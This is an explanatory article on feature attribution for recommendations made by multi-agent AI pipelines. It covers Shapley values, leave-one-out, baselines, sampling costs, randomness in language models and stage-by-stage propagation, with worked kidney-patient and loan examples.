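# Feature attribution for recommendations produced by multi-agent AI pipelines

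## The pipeline, its inputs and what an attribution score says

Feature attribution methods explain one output of an automated system. They give each piece of information that went into the output a number, its attribution score, for how much it contributed. Researchers developed these methods for single machine-learning models. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of a model that decides on loans, where attribution scores show how influential each feature was in the decision on a specific applicant.

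Some recommendations now come from several AI agents that pass work to one another. Developers have built or proposed such systems to monitor cryptocurrency payments for money laundering, explain mortality predictions in intensive care and assemble shopping bundles. Often one agent reads the raw data and writes a summary, and the next agent reads only the summary. A blood test result that led to the recommendation may therefore reach the last agent only as half a sentence in another agent's message. An attribution then has to trace the recommendation back through each rewritten message to the original data.

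### The pipeline as a graph

An input factor is a piece of information that enters the pipeline from outside, such as a laboratory value, a debt figure or a sentence in a document. An agent is a component with its own role, usually a large language model (LLM, the technology behind chatbots) with instructions and tools. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025), a framework for multi-agent recommender systems, also counts conventional ranking models, fixed rules and human-review modules as agents. A pipeline is several agents that send each other messages, such as summaries, flags, scores or arguments, and produce one recommendation at the end.

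Researchers usually draw a pipeline as a directed graph, with agents as points and messages as arrows. In *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an arrow from one agent to another means the second can read the first's output. The graph has no loops, each agent runs after all the agents it reads from, and a designated last agent produces the final output. Every agent also sees the original query. *From Agents to Edges* (2026) uses nearly the same graph but gives each agent only the information its access rules allow.

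Whether later agents can see the raw input matters for attribution, because if they can, a factor can reach the final recommendation both in its original form and inside a message from an earlier agent. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits an anti-money-laundering pipeline in which a detector's risk score similarly takes two routes. The score goes into the prompt of an LLM that judges the case, and also into a fixed rule that helps decide what happens next.

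*From Agents to Edges* also includes a term for randomness during the run in its formula for the final output, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. For many pipelines, "the output" therefore has to mean a probability, which takes repeated runs to estimate.

A further complication is that the sequence of steps in some pipelines is not fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from systems in which models choose their own steps and tools. (Anthropic uses "agent" only for the second kind; the broader sense given above covers both.) *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) uses a workflow with four steps in sequence: a clinical data interpreter, a guideline consultant, a differential reasoner and a synthesizer. The design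 in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows loops, and an agent with several possible successors names the next one in a tag at the end of its summary.

The line between the two is blurry. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo imagine a party-planning pipeline that always fetches cakes, then decorations, then favours, then checks and ranks all the items. It has specialised roles, tools and memory but never chooses its next step, so they call it agentic in structure but not autonomous in control. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent workflows, classifies a pipeline as static even if it contains a branch such as "if retrieval fails, retry once", because the designer wrote the branch in advance.

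Yue and colleagues also distinguish the reusable template, the graph that a particular run used, and the trace, which is the record of what happened in that run. Attribution concerns the graph of a particular run, which causes a problem in self-directing systems because changing the input can change the graph. Suppose a high creatinine value (a blood marker of poor kidney function) leads a coordinating agent to call a kidney specialist agent. Without the creatinine value, the specialist never runs. The specialist's original message then has nothing to be compared with, and the effect of the creatinine includes the effect of calling the specialist. A fixed chain without branches sends every version of the input through the same agents, so each agent's messages can be compared across runs.

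### Which input, which agent, which mistake

Someone who asks why a pipeline recommended something may want to know which input or agent mattered, or which step went wrong. Researchers use "attribution" for all three questions, but an answer to one can be useless for another.

A patient or a loan applicant usually wants to know which inputs affected the recommendation, such as a creatinine level, a debt or a missed payment. The answer is a list of facts about the case, each with a score.

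An auditor may care more about the agents. In the pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues studied, one agent investigates a transaction, another retrieves regulatory clauses, an LLM judge gives a verdict and a gate checks the verdict against the clauses. A fixed rule can also flag the case based on a wallet's risk score, bypassing the judge. That rule received about 94% of the credit for flags. A language model writes the justifications for such decisions, and a reader who relied on them to learn what decided the case would have looked at the wrong component.

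The same team tried its method on OCR-APT, a published system in which a graph model flags suspicious computer activity and an LLM writes an attack report on whatever the graph model flags. The researchers handed the LLM all 26 candidates, 18 of them benign, and it reported every one as an attack. Only the graph model's selection was doing any deciding. (The test used a small local model in place of the original one, so it is weak evidence about OCR-APT as its makers ran it.)

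Overall accuracy figures do not show which agent caused a recommendation. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), which evaluates an eight-agent system for writing prompts, acknowledges that no outcome its users see can be traced to one agent, since each agent uses the previous one's output. Removing a component and measuring the drop in accuracy is more informative, but Chaughule and colleagues point out that this gives an average over many cases. An auditor cannot use it to determine whether the component caused a particular decision.

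Failure attribution looks for the mistake that made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as one agent's action at one step that, if replaced with a correct action, would make the failed run succeed once the later steps adjusted. If a run contains several such errors, the earliest counts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also looks for the earliest step whose error makes the system fail. It scores the step and the agent separately because an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

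This definition requires a failed run and some idea of what the correct action would have been. A bank that has refused a loan may have neither. Even when a run has failed, the mistake and the influential input can lie in different places. For example, a pipeline might refuse a loan because its document agent never reads past page one and the applicant's proof of repayment is on page two. As an input factor, the proof scores zero because the output is the same with or without it, but the agent's failure to read it is the mistake that someone debugging the system needs to find.

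### Removing a factor and measuring the change

Most attribution scores are based on how the output changes when something is removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods work this way and differ only in how they remove a factor, which behaviour of the system they measure, and how they summarise the measurements as a score. The paper focuses on machine-learning models, but it notes that the approach can explain "virtually any function" that accommodates missing inputs. This includes a whole pipeline, provided it still runs when a factor is removed.

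Removing a factor requires a baseline, which is whatever stands in for it. For a laboratory result, this might be a blank field, a normal value or the value of a typical patient. A score compares the actual case with one that uses the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects what the score means. Agents need baselines too. Chaughule and colleagues fix one for each component before computing anything, and call it a null policy. When switched off, a judge abstains, a gate lets everything through and a rule never fires.

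The value function turns the pipeline's output into a number. For a yes-or-no recommendation, the natural choice is the probability that the pipeline makes it. For free text, one can measure similarity to the original text, but a harmless change of wording may then look like an effect. It helps to define the event precisely. In the money-laundering pipeline, "flagged" and "seen by a human" are different events, and a component can be responsible for one and have no effect on the other.

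A coalition is a subset of the factors (or of the agents) that stays in place while baselines replace the rest. Write $N$ for the set of all factors, $x$ for their actual values, $x'$ for the baseline values and $f$ for the pipeline together with its value function. The value of a coalition $S$ is then

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}),$$

that is, the number that comes out when the factors in $S$ have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi call scores built on this definition Baseline Shapley. What remains is to turn the values of all these coalitions into one score per factor.

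### A kidney patient and a risky drug

A small invented pipeline illustrates the arithmetic. A laboratory agent reads two findings, high creatinine ($x_1$) and low urine output ($x_2$), and writes "kidney impaired" if either is present. A pharmacy agent checks the drug list for a risky drug ($x_3$) and writes "risky drug" if it finds one. A final agent recommends stopping the drug if it receives both messages. All three agents are deterministic. In this example, the patient has all three factors, and the baseline is a patient with none of them.

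The value function is 1 if the pipeline recommends stopping the drug and 0 otherwise. Three coalitions have value 1: creatinine with the drug, urine output with the drug, and all three together. The other five, including the empty one, have value 0.

Leave-one-out is the simplest score. It removes one factor, keeps the others and records the change:

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Leave-one-out gives creatinine a score of 0, because without the high creatinine, the low urine output still makes the laboratory agent write "kidney impaired" and the recommendation stands. Urine output scores 0 for the same reason. The drug scores 1, because the recommendation disappears without it.

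These scores are odd as a list of what mattered, because the final agent needed a message about the kidneys and both findings that could produce it score zero. Removing both findings together also removes the recommendation. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the flaw with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the result at 1, so both look irrelevant, even though the result comes only from them.

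Their remedy is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides what a group of players achieves together among its members. Let the factors arrive one at a time, starting from the baseline patient, and credit each with the change in the output at the moment it arrives. Then average over every possible order of arrival. Three factors have six orders:

| Order of arrival | Output after each arrival | Factor that gets the credit |
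|---|---|---|
| creatinine, urine output, drug | 0, 0, 1 | drug |
| creatinine, drug, urine output | 0, 1, 1 | drug |
| urine output, creatinine, drug | 0, 0, 1 | drug |
| urine output, drug, creatinine | 0, 1, 1 | drug |
| drug, creatinine, urine output | 0, 1, 1 | creatinine |
| drug, urine output, creatinine | 0, 1, 1 | urine output |

The drug tips the output in four orders of six and each kidney finding in one, so the Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The usual formula does the same sum without listing the orders:

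$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of factor $i$ and $n$ is the number of factors. The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution, the change in value when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways, and the factors after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways.

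Adding creatinine changes the value only when the coalition contains the drug alone, where the value rises from 0 to 1. That coalition's weight is $1! \cdot 1!/3! = 1/6$, so creatinine's score is 1/6. For the drug, the coalitions "creatinine alone" and "urine output alone" contribute 1/6 each, and the coalition of both contributes $2! \cdot 0!/3! = 1/3$, so the drug's score is 2/3.

The two methods disagree because leave-one-out measures each factor's effect only when all the others are present. Creatinine and urine output can stand in for each other, so each hides the other's effect. The Shapley value also includes cases where only one of them is present, and its effect shows there.

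Both sets of scores are valid, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out shows whether the advice would have been different had this creatinine value been normal, and here it would not. The Shapley value divides the whole difference in output between this patient and the baseline patient among the features, so its scores always add up to that difference, which is 1 here. The leave-one-out scores also add up to 1 in this case, but only by coincidence; for "1 OR 1" they add up to 0. Creatinine's Shapley score of 1/6 means that it changes the output in one of the six orders. This score describes how the pipeline behaves and doesn't measure how much harm the creatinine level signals for the patient.

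Leave-one-out requires the original run and one more per factor. The exact Shapley value requires one run for every coalition of factors, which is 8 runs for three factors and more than a million for twenty.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko restate a theorem that the Shapley value is the only division satisfying four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this does not establish one correct attribution, because the theorem applies only once someone has chosen the value function $v$, and different choices give very different results.

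In the kidney example, suppose we instead compare the patient with someone who takes the same drug and has healthy kidneys. The drug no longer distinguishes the two patients, so it scores 0, while creatinine and urine output score 1/2 each. These scores explain why this patient got the advice when other people on the drug do not. The earlier scores are also correct, but they explain why this patient got it when someone with none of the three factors would not.

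### Five approaches and three disputes

The calculation above treats the pipeline as a black box. It changes the inputs, runs all the agents again and uses only the final recommendation. Another approach passes scores back from the recommendation to the messages, and from the messages to the inputs. With Shapley values at each stage, this gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in the kidney example, for the same patient and baseline. A third approach divides the credit among the agents. One can also follow the recommendation back through the trace without changing the run, or ask the agents for their reasons.

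The approaches define a factor's effect differently once an agent has rewritten that factor. A full re-run lets every later agent respond to the change, while frozen replay holds the other agents' recorded messages fixed, and the two can give different scores. There is also no agreement on how to show that an attribution is correct, since a real pipeline, unlike the kidney example, has no known correct attribution to compare it with. The last dispute is whether explaining a recommendation afterwards is good enough where errors have serious consequences, such as in a hospital ward or a credit department, or whether developers should build the reasons into the pipeline from the start.

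## Changing the inputs and running the whole pipeline again

A full re-run treats the whole pipeline as one function. The tester must be able to run the pipeline on altered cases, but doesn't need to see the agents' prompts, messages or internal calculations.

That matters because many pipelines use commercial language models, which outsiders can query but not inspect. Some attribution methods rely on a model's gradients (how much the output responds to tiny changes in each input) or on its attention weights (how strongly it links one word to another). *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that proprietary interfaces don't provide either, and that attention often does not reflect how the model produced its text.

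A full re-run also accounts for everything that happens between input and output. If the laboratory agent leaves a finding out of its summary and no other agent sees it, the finding scores zero. If a factor reaches the last agent by two routes, its score includes the effects of both. Two pipelines that always give the same recommendations get the same scores, however developers divided the work among agents. Sundararajan and Najmi show that scores computed layer by layer inside a neural network lack this property.

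The result also comes close to answering a rejected loan applicant's question of whether the bank would have lent to her without the missed payment. She has little interest in which agent gave the missed payment its weight.

### Choosing the factors and the baseline

The first step is to list the factors. In a structured record these can be the fields, and in a document they can be words, sentences or whole sections. A score for "the medical record" is too coarse to be useful, but single words are often so redundant that removing any one of them changes nothing. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) splits texts into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, and lets users exclude parts they aren't interested in, such as the fixed wording of a prompt.

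Each factor then needs a baseline. For a sentence, this can be a deletion or a placeholder. Leaving a laboratory value blank is risky, because an agent may react to the gap itself, for example by asking for the test.

The choice of baseline can also make the explanation more useful. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss an applicant who was refused a loan and wants to know what she could change. If the baseline applicant is her age, age scores zero and the refusal is attributed entirely to other factors, such as her education.

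Where no single baseline is compelling, one can draw baselines at random from a population and average the scores. This gives another Shapley value. Suppose an audit pipeline gives a company one priority point for missing invoices and one for late accounts. Missing invoices occur at 10% of companies and late accounts at 50%, independently of each other. A company with both problems gets two points. Compared with a company that has neither problem, each factor scores 1. Compared with companies drawn at random, missing invoices score 0.9 and late accounts 0.5, because the average company already has 0.1 points for the one and 0.5 for the other. The pipeline treats the two problems identically in both calculations. (Sundararajan and Najmi give an abstract example of the same form.)

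Another version uses past cases instead of altering the current one. It sets the value of a coalition to the average output over past cases that share the coalition's values, and this can credit a factor that the pipeline never uses. Imagine a loan pipeline that refuses everyone with a missed payment and ignores postcodes. In the bank's past data, half the applicants have a missed payment and live in one postcode, and the other half have no missed payment and live elsewhere. Take a refused applicant from the first group. The refusal rate is 0.5 across all past applicants, and 1 among those who share her postcode, her missed payment or both. Whichever factor is added first therefore gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 1/4. If the pipeline is instead rerun using an applicant from the second group as the baseline, the missed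 payment scores 1 and the postcode 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model did not use seven of its ten features, yet the version based on past cases gave those seven non-zero scores. In a fairness audit, such scores could lead someone to conclude that a pipeline uses a feature it never reads. This version also fails when no past case shares any value with the case being explained, as can happen with precise laboratory values. All factors then get equal scores, whatever the pipeline does.

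Replacing values and re-running the pipeline is the better way to find out what it used. But mixing real and baseline values can create impossible patients, and the pipeline's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones.

### Turning a text into a number

Many pipelines write their recommendation as a paragraph, which is harder to score than a yes or no. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several ways of converting text into a number. One is to remove part of the input and compute the probability the model then assigns to its original output, which requires access to the model's probabilities. With text alone, one can compare the new output with the original, for instance by using a second model to check whether the original implies the new version.

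A common shortcut is embedding similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the model represents the texts as similar. If removing a factor makes the new text less similar to the original, the factor gets a high score.

Embedding models can rate a text and its opposite as very similar. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. People had rated the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, but one embedding model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine models tested rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave both the same score.

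Cao also ran a larger test on a standard collection of sentence pairs. For pairs that people had rated as roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8), the models scored a sentence as closer to its own negation than to its partner in about 52% of cases on average. For pairs that people considered nearly identical, this still happened in about 23% of cases.

In a pipeline, "stop the drug because of the kidney results" and "do not stop the drug because of the kidney results" may therefore get a similarity close to 1. A factor that reverses the advice could then score lower than one that only changes the report's style. Similarity is less of a problem for summaries, where a missing factor usually means missing content. For summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some text-only measures produced explanations close to those based on the model's own probabilities.

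A safer value function for a recommendation scores only the decision stated in the text. A language model can identify that decision, but the question it is given should be narrow, such as "Does this text recommend stopping the drug?" *MaxShapley* (2025), which presents a method for dividing credit among the sources of an AI search engine, reports that a language model grading whole answers could give similar answers different grades, which made the Shapley values unstable. A narrow question leaves less room for such variation, and a person can check a sample of the replies.

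*MaxShapley* addresses this by splitting the original answer into key points, having a model judge how well each source supports each point, and calculating all the scores from those judgements. This is stable and takes little compute, but it measures only how well the sources support the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused a model to make it. If a model misreads a document and draws a false conclusion, the document caused the conclusion without supporting it. Detecting this requires removing the document and running the model again.

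### Estimating the scores

Leave-one-out requires the least planning and only eleven versions of the case for ten factors, but it misses factors that can substitute for each other, like the two kidney findings.

Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which factors can be added. With ten factors, twenty random orders involve at most 182 different coalitions, compared with 1,024 for the exact calculation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes an even smaller sample for language models, with $2p+1$ coalitions for $p$ pieces of text, or 21 for ten pieces.

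ContextCite instead fits a simple model that predicts the effect of removing parts of the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed it for a single language model that answers a question using a supplied text. It removes about half of the sentences at random, computes how probable the original answer still is, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight, which serves as its attribution score.

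Two details make this work with few runs. The linear model predicts the logit of the probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises non-zero weights, so most sentences get a weight of exactly zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

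The researchers tested the method on two question-answering datasets and one news summary dataset, using two small language models. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less probable the original answer became. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and embedding similarity. In a separate test, they hid malicious instructions in the text, and ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. *TokenShapley* (2025) notes that the method is mainly suited to sentences, because fitting a weight for every word takes a lot of computation.

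A linear model adds up effects, so it can misrepresent factors that only work together. In the kidney example, the final agent requires both a kidney message and a drug message. An ordinary linear fit to all eight coalitions (without the logit or the penalty) gives weights of 1/4 for each kidney finding and 3/4 for the drug. These add up to 5/4, although including all three raises the output by only 1. The fitted model also predicts 1/2 for a patient with the drug and healthy kidneys, for whom the pipeline never recommends stopping. Comparing such predictions with a few extra runs can show that a linear explanation does not fit.

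ContextCite can also compute the original answer's probability exactly, by feeding that answer to a single model. In a pipeline, the probability depends on messages that earlier agents may word differently each time, so estimating it requires running those agents repeatedly and averaging the resulting probabilities.

### AgentSHAP: a test with tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies Shapley sampling to an agent that can call tools such as a calculator or a stock-price service, with the tools as the players. The method runs the agent on the same question with different subsets of tools. The value of a subset is the embedding similarity between the resulting answer and the answer with all tools. The method always tests the removal of each single tool and adds a random sample of other subsets. For eight tools, this took about 130 evaluations out of a possible 256.

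The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and questions from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three repetitions on nine questions, with three tools | The expected tool always came first; average similarity between repeated sets of scores was 0.945 |
| Removing the highest- or lowest-scoring tool | Similarity to the original answer fell by 0.67 or 0.05 |
| Adding four irrelevant tools to three relevant ones | The expected tool averaged 0.53 and irrelevant tools 0.07; the expected tool came first for six of seven questions |
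| Mathematics, finance and general knowledge, with six tools | The expected tool averaged 0.45, 0.55 and 0.57 in its own field; it came first for 86% of questions |

The scores clearly identify the right tool when a question has an obvious one. But the first test is a weak check on sampling error, because with three tools the method already evaluates most of the eight subsets. The removal test is partly circular, because the method also uses the drop in similarity to calculate the scores. Part of the 0.05 for unimportant tools may come from rewording, because an agent rarely writes the same answer twice. Re-running the agent a few times with all its tools would show how much similarity falls when no tool is removed.

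Horovicz tested a single agent and left multi-agent systems to future work. The scores also don't show whether two tools are useful only together, or whether the order of calls mattered. The approach can be applied to a pipeline by treating the input factors as the players, but randomness can enter at more points in a pipeline than in a single agent.

### When the same input gives different recommendations

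Language models generate text partly at random, so the same patient record can lead to "stop the drug" in one run and "continue" in the next. This randomness undermines the mathematical guarantees that make the Shapley value attractive.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which guarantees survive. The one that fails is efficiency, the guarantee that the scores add up to the difference between the full case and the baseline. With two factors $a$ and $b$, the scores are

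$$\phi_a = \tfrac12[v(a)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(ab)-v(b)],$$
$$\phi_b = \tfrac12[v(b)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(ab)-v(a)].$$

In their sum, $v(a)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does $v(b)$. These terms cancel if $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ each have a single fixed value. But if the program runs the pipeline again every time it needs $v(a)$, it may get 1 the first time and 0 the second, which makes the total off by a half.

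Two other guarantees hold only in a weak form. Factors with equal effects get equal scores, and a factor with no effect gets zero, provided the measured outputs show exactly this in every coalition. This rarely happens when outputs are random, so a factor that the pipeline ignores can get a non-zero score by chance.

Storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it restores all three guarantees and cuts the number of calls from about $n2^n$ to $2^n$ for $n$ factors. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing results can make the system look less random than it is, because each stored result is only one of several that could have occurred. Averaging repeated runs gives more stable scores, but the totals still won't match exactly if the program draws new averages each time. A program can do both by averaging many runs for each coalition and storing the average. *MeClear* (2026), a method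 that uses Shapley values to decide which memories an agent should delete, similarly holds its estimated values fixed, so that the scores add up and only the choice of random orders introduces further error. However, scores can add up exactly even when every stored value is a poor estimate.

Running each version only once can give a misleading estimate of a factor's effect. Suppose a pipeline recommends stopping a drug in 80% of runs when a factor is present and in 60% when it is absent. With one run of each version, there is a 56% chance that both give the same answer, which looks like no effect, and a 12% chance that the recommendation appears only without the factor, which looks like an effect in the wrong direction.

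The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs per version that would detect this difference with 80% probability (the power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.8\cdot 0.2 + 0.6\cdot 0.4]}{(0.8-0.6)^2} \approx 78.5.$$

The test therefore needs 79 runs with the factor and 79 without. Smaller effects need far more runs, such as 291 of each version to tell 80% from 70%. Measuring an effect precisely also takes more runs than detecting it. With 79 runs of each version, an observed difference of 20 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6 to 34 points, which is too wide to support ranking a factor at 0.21 above one at 0.18.

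However, more runs won't settle the ranking of two factors with equal effects, because chance decides which comes out ahead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines a related problem in single models, where correlated features can substitute for each other. In its simulations, the order of two features with symmetric roles flipped between 44% and 53% of the time, while the order of features with clearly different roles never flipped. It is more honest to report factors with equal effects as tied than to rank them.

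### The number of runs, and how to reduce it

With ten factors and 79 runs per version, leave-one-out takes $11 \times 79 = 869$ pipeline runs for one recommendation. Running all subsets takes $1{,}024 \times 79 = 80{,}896$. If each run takes a minute and the runs are sequential, leave-one-out takes about 14 hours and all subsets take about 56 days. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) argues that some of these runs are unavoidable, because a black-box method can get information about the system only by running it, and more factors require more runs.

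One way to reduce the number of runs is to have each run provide information about all factors at once, as ContextCite does. If each of the ten factors has an even chance of being present in each run, 158 runs will include about 79 with any given factor and 79 without it. That could be enough to detect the 20-point effect above with far fewer than 869 runs. But about half the other factors are missing in a typical run, so the effect may be smaller than in the actual case, or absent if the factor only matters in combination with others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues address this by removing only a few pieces at a time, which keeps the altered cases close to the original.

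Naudot and colleagues tried a compromise that computes Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring factors while keeping all others in place. With ten factors and a window of three, it evaluates at most 64 coalitions. They tested it on a language model that had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. The method's scores were generally steadier than those from leave-one-out, but unlike full Shapley values, they don't have to add up to the combined effect of all the factors, and they can depend on which factors are next to each other in the list.

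Grouping factors can save even more computation. *Shapley in Context* (2026) attributes a company's risk score to the sections of its annual report. The risk disclosures of large US companies average about 13.5 pages but only five headings. Treating each heading as one factor leaves $2^5 = 32$ subsets, few enough to run them all. One can then split the sections that matter into smaller factors. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) scores whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. In its question-answering data, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

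That shortcut depends on sentences not duplicating each other. In the kidney example, scoring the two laboratory findings as a group would correctly show that they mattered, but then scoring each one separately with leave-one-out would suggest that neither did.

A smaller model can also stand in for the larger one. Liu and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to estimate leave-one-out scores for one with 70 billion from the same family, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated. Small models could also discard half of the sources while keeping 90% of the important ones. They made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings by combining stand-in models, grouping and the reuse of intermediate calculations.

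These results come from single models whose internal calculations and output probabilities the researchers could access. A stand-in for a pipeline would need a smaller model for each agent, and a small difference in an early summary could change what all the later agents do. It is therefore safer to use the stand-in only to screen factors, then run the real pipeline on those that remain. If three of ten factors remain after screening, running each of their eight coalitions 79 times takes 632 runs, fewer than leave-one-out would take on the original ten. The screening should remove factors in groups as well as one at a time, because otherwise it would discard both kidney findings.

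## Passing attributions back through the pipeline stage by stage

Only someone who can run every part of the pipeline can do a full re-run, and in lending there may be no such person. A bank may buy a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another, and neither company wants to hand over its model. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) proposes that each owner explain only its own model. The bank works out how much its decision depended on each score and on its own data, and tells each company how much its score counted. The companies divide these numbers among the facts behind the scores, such as missed payments, and send the results back to the bank, which can pass them on to the applicant.

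Without this exchange, the applicant would learn only that her credit score counted against her, not what went into it. Chen and colleagues add that an opaque score can hide discrimination, for example if it relies on data that correlate with race. The exchange works only if the companies cooperate and all use the same baseline applicants. The companies do not share their models or raw data, although the attributions reveal something about both.

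The scores for the intermediate messages are also informative. In the preprint of their paper, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) used five neural networks to predict people's risk of death from health survey data, and another model to combine the five predictions. When the combining model was a weighted sum, it relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. When it consisted of decision trees, a high prediction from one of those two networks lowered the combined prediction. Someone who only changed the survey answers and re-ran all the models would not notice this.

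### The generalized rescale rule

The calculation starts with the last model, where an ordinary attribution method scores each message the model received. The rule then splits each message's score among the inputs of the model that produced the message, in proportion to how much of the message's change from the baseline each input accounts for.

Suppose an applicant's credit score is 60 points below the baseline applicant's. A missed payment accounts for 45 of those points and a short credit history for 15. If the credit score lowers the probability of approval by 0.4, the missed payment gets an attribution of $-0.3$ and the short history $-0.1$.

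In general, let $m_j$ be the value of message $j$ in the actual case and $m'_j$ its value in the baseline case. Write $\phi_{ij}$ for the part of the change $m_j - m'_j$ that the local method attributes to input $i$, and $\psi(m_j)$ for the score that the message received from the later stage. The score of input $i$ is then

$$\psi(x_i) = \sum_j \psi(m_j)\,\frac{\phi_{ij}}{m_j - m'_j}.$$

If a message is the same in both cases, the rule sets its fraction to zero. In a longer pipeline, the formula applies again at each earlier stage, back to the original inputs.

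Every local method has to satisfy efficiency, meaning that its scores add up to the change in the output it explains. The fractions for each message then add up to 1, so the message's whole score passes to the previous stage. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that the scores at every stage add up to the change in the final output. Leave-one-out does not satisfy efficiency. In the kidney example, it gives both laboratory findings a score of zero within the laboratory agent, so any credit the kidney message had received would be lost.

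The rule extends one from DeepLIFT, which passes scores back through the layers of a neural network. An earlier workshop paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), passed scores from a tree model back into a neural network. The 2022 version handles any series of linear models, trees and neural networks, and averages the results over many baseline cases. It gives exact Shapley values if every stage is linear and approximates them otherwise.

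### Experiments on series of models

Chen and colleagues compared the rule with three methods that treat the whole series as a black box. IME and KernelSHAP estimate Shapley values by sampling, and LIME fits a simple model to altered copies of the case. They tested each method by replacing the features with the highest positive or negative scores and measuring how much the output changed.

| Series of models | Features replaced | Result for the rescale rule |
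|---|---|---|
| Fraud model and credit model feeding a bank's model of loan repayment | Top 5 of 22 | Competitive with IME and KernelSHAP and several orders of magnitude faster; much better than LIME and about ten times faster |
| Neural network feeding a tree model that recognises handwritten zeros | Top 10% of pixels | Comparable to IME, better than KernelSHAP and LIME; about ten times faster |
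| Tree model predicting death, followed by a calculation of its error | Features that raise or lower the error | Competitive for features that raise the error, best for those that lower it; about 100 times faster |

The loan data came from real homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their homes, but the companies were simulated. The fraud model had three of the features, the credit model nine and the bank's model the other ten plus the two scores. Explaining the bank's model alone showed that both scores mattered a great deal. Passing the attributions back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. (Oddly, a more recent missed payment counted in the applicant's favour, which may reflect how the data set codes people who never missed one.)

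The third experiment shows how the method can help debug a model. The researchers recorded body weight in pounds instead of kilograms in part of the test data. Attributions for the model's error pointed to weight as the source of many mistakes about people who had died, but did not clearly reveal the fault among survivors.

These results support the rule for numerical models. However, the replacement test mainly checks whether the important features rank highest, and provides little evidence about whether one feature should score twice as much as another. One team also trained all the models, so the test did not cover the difficulty of getting separate companies to agree on baselines.

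### A different answer for the kidney patient

In the kidney example, the final agent needs both a kidney message and a drug message, so each message gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Within the laboratory agent, either high creatinine or low urine output is enough to produce the kidney message, so they split its score and get 1/4 each. The drug message depends only on the drug, which therefore gets 1/2.

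A full re-run gave 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which also add up to 1. The two sets of scores differ because the stage-by-stage calculation treats the two laboratory findings as a group.

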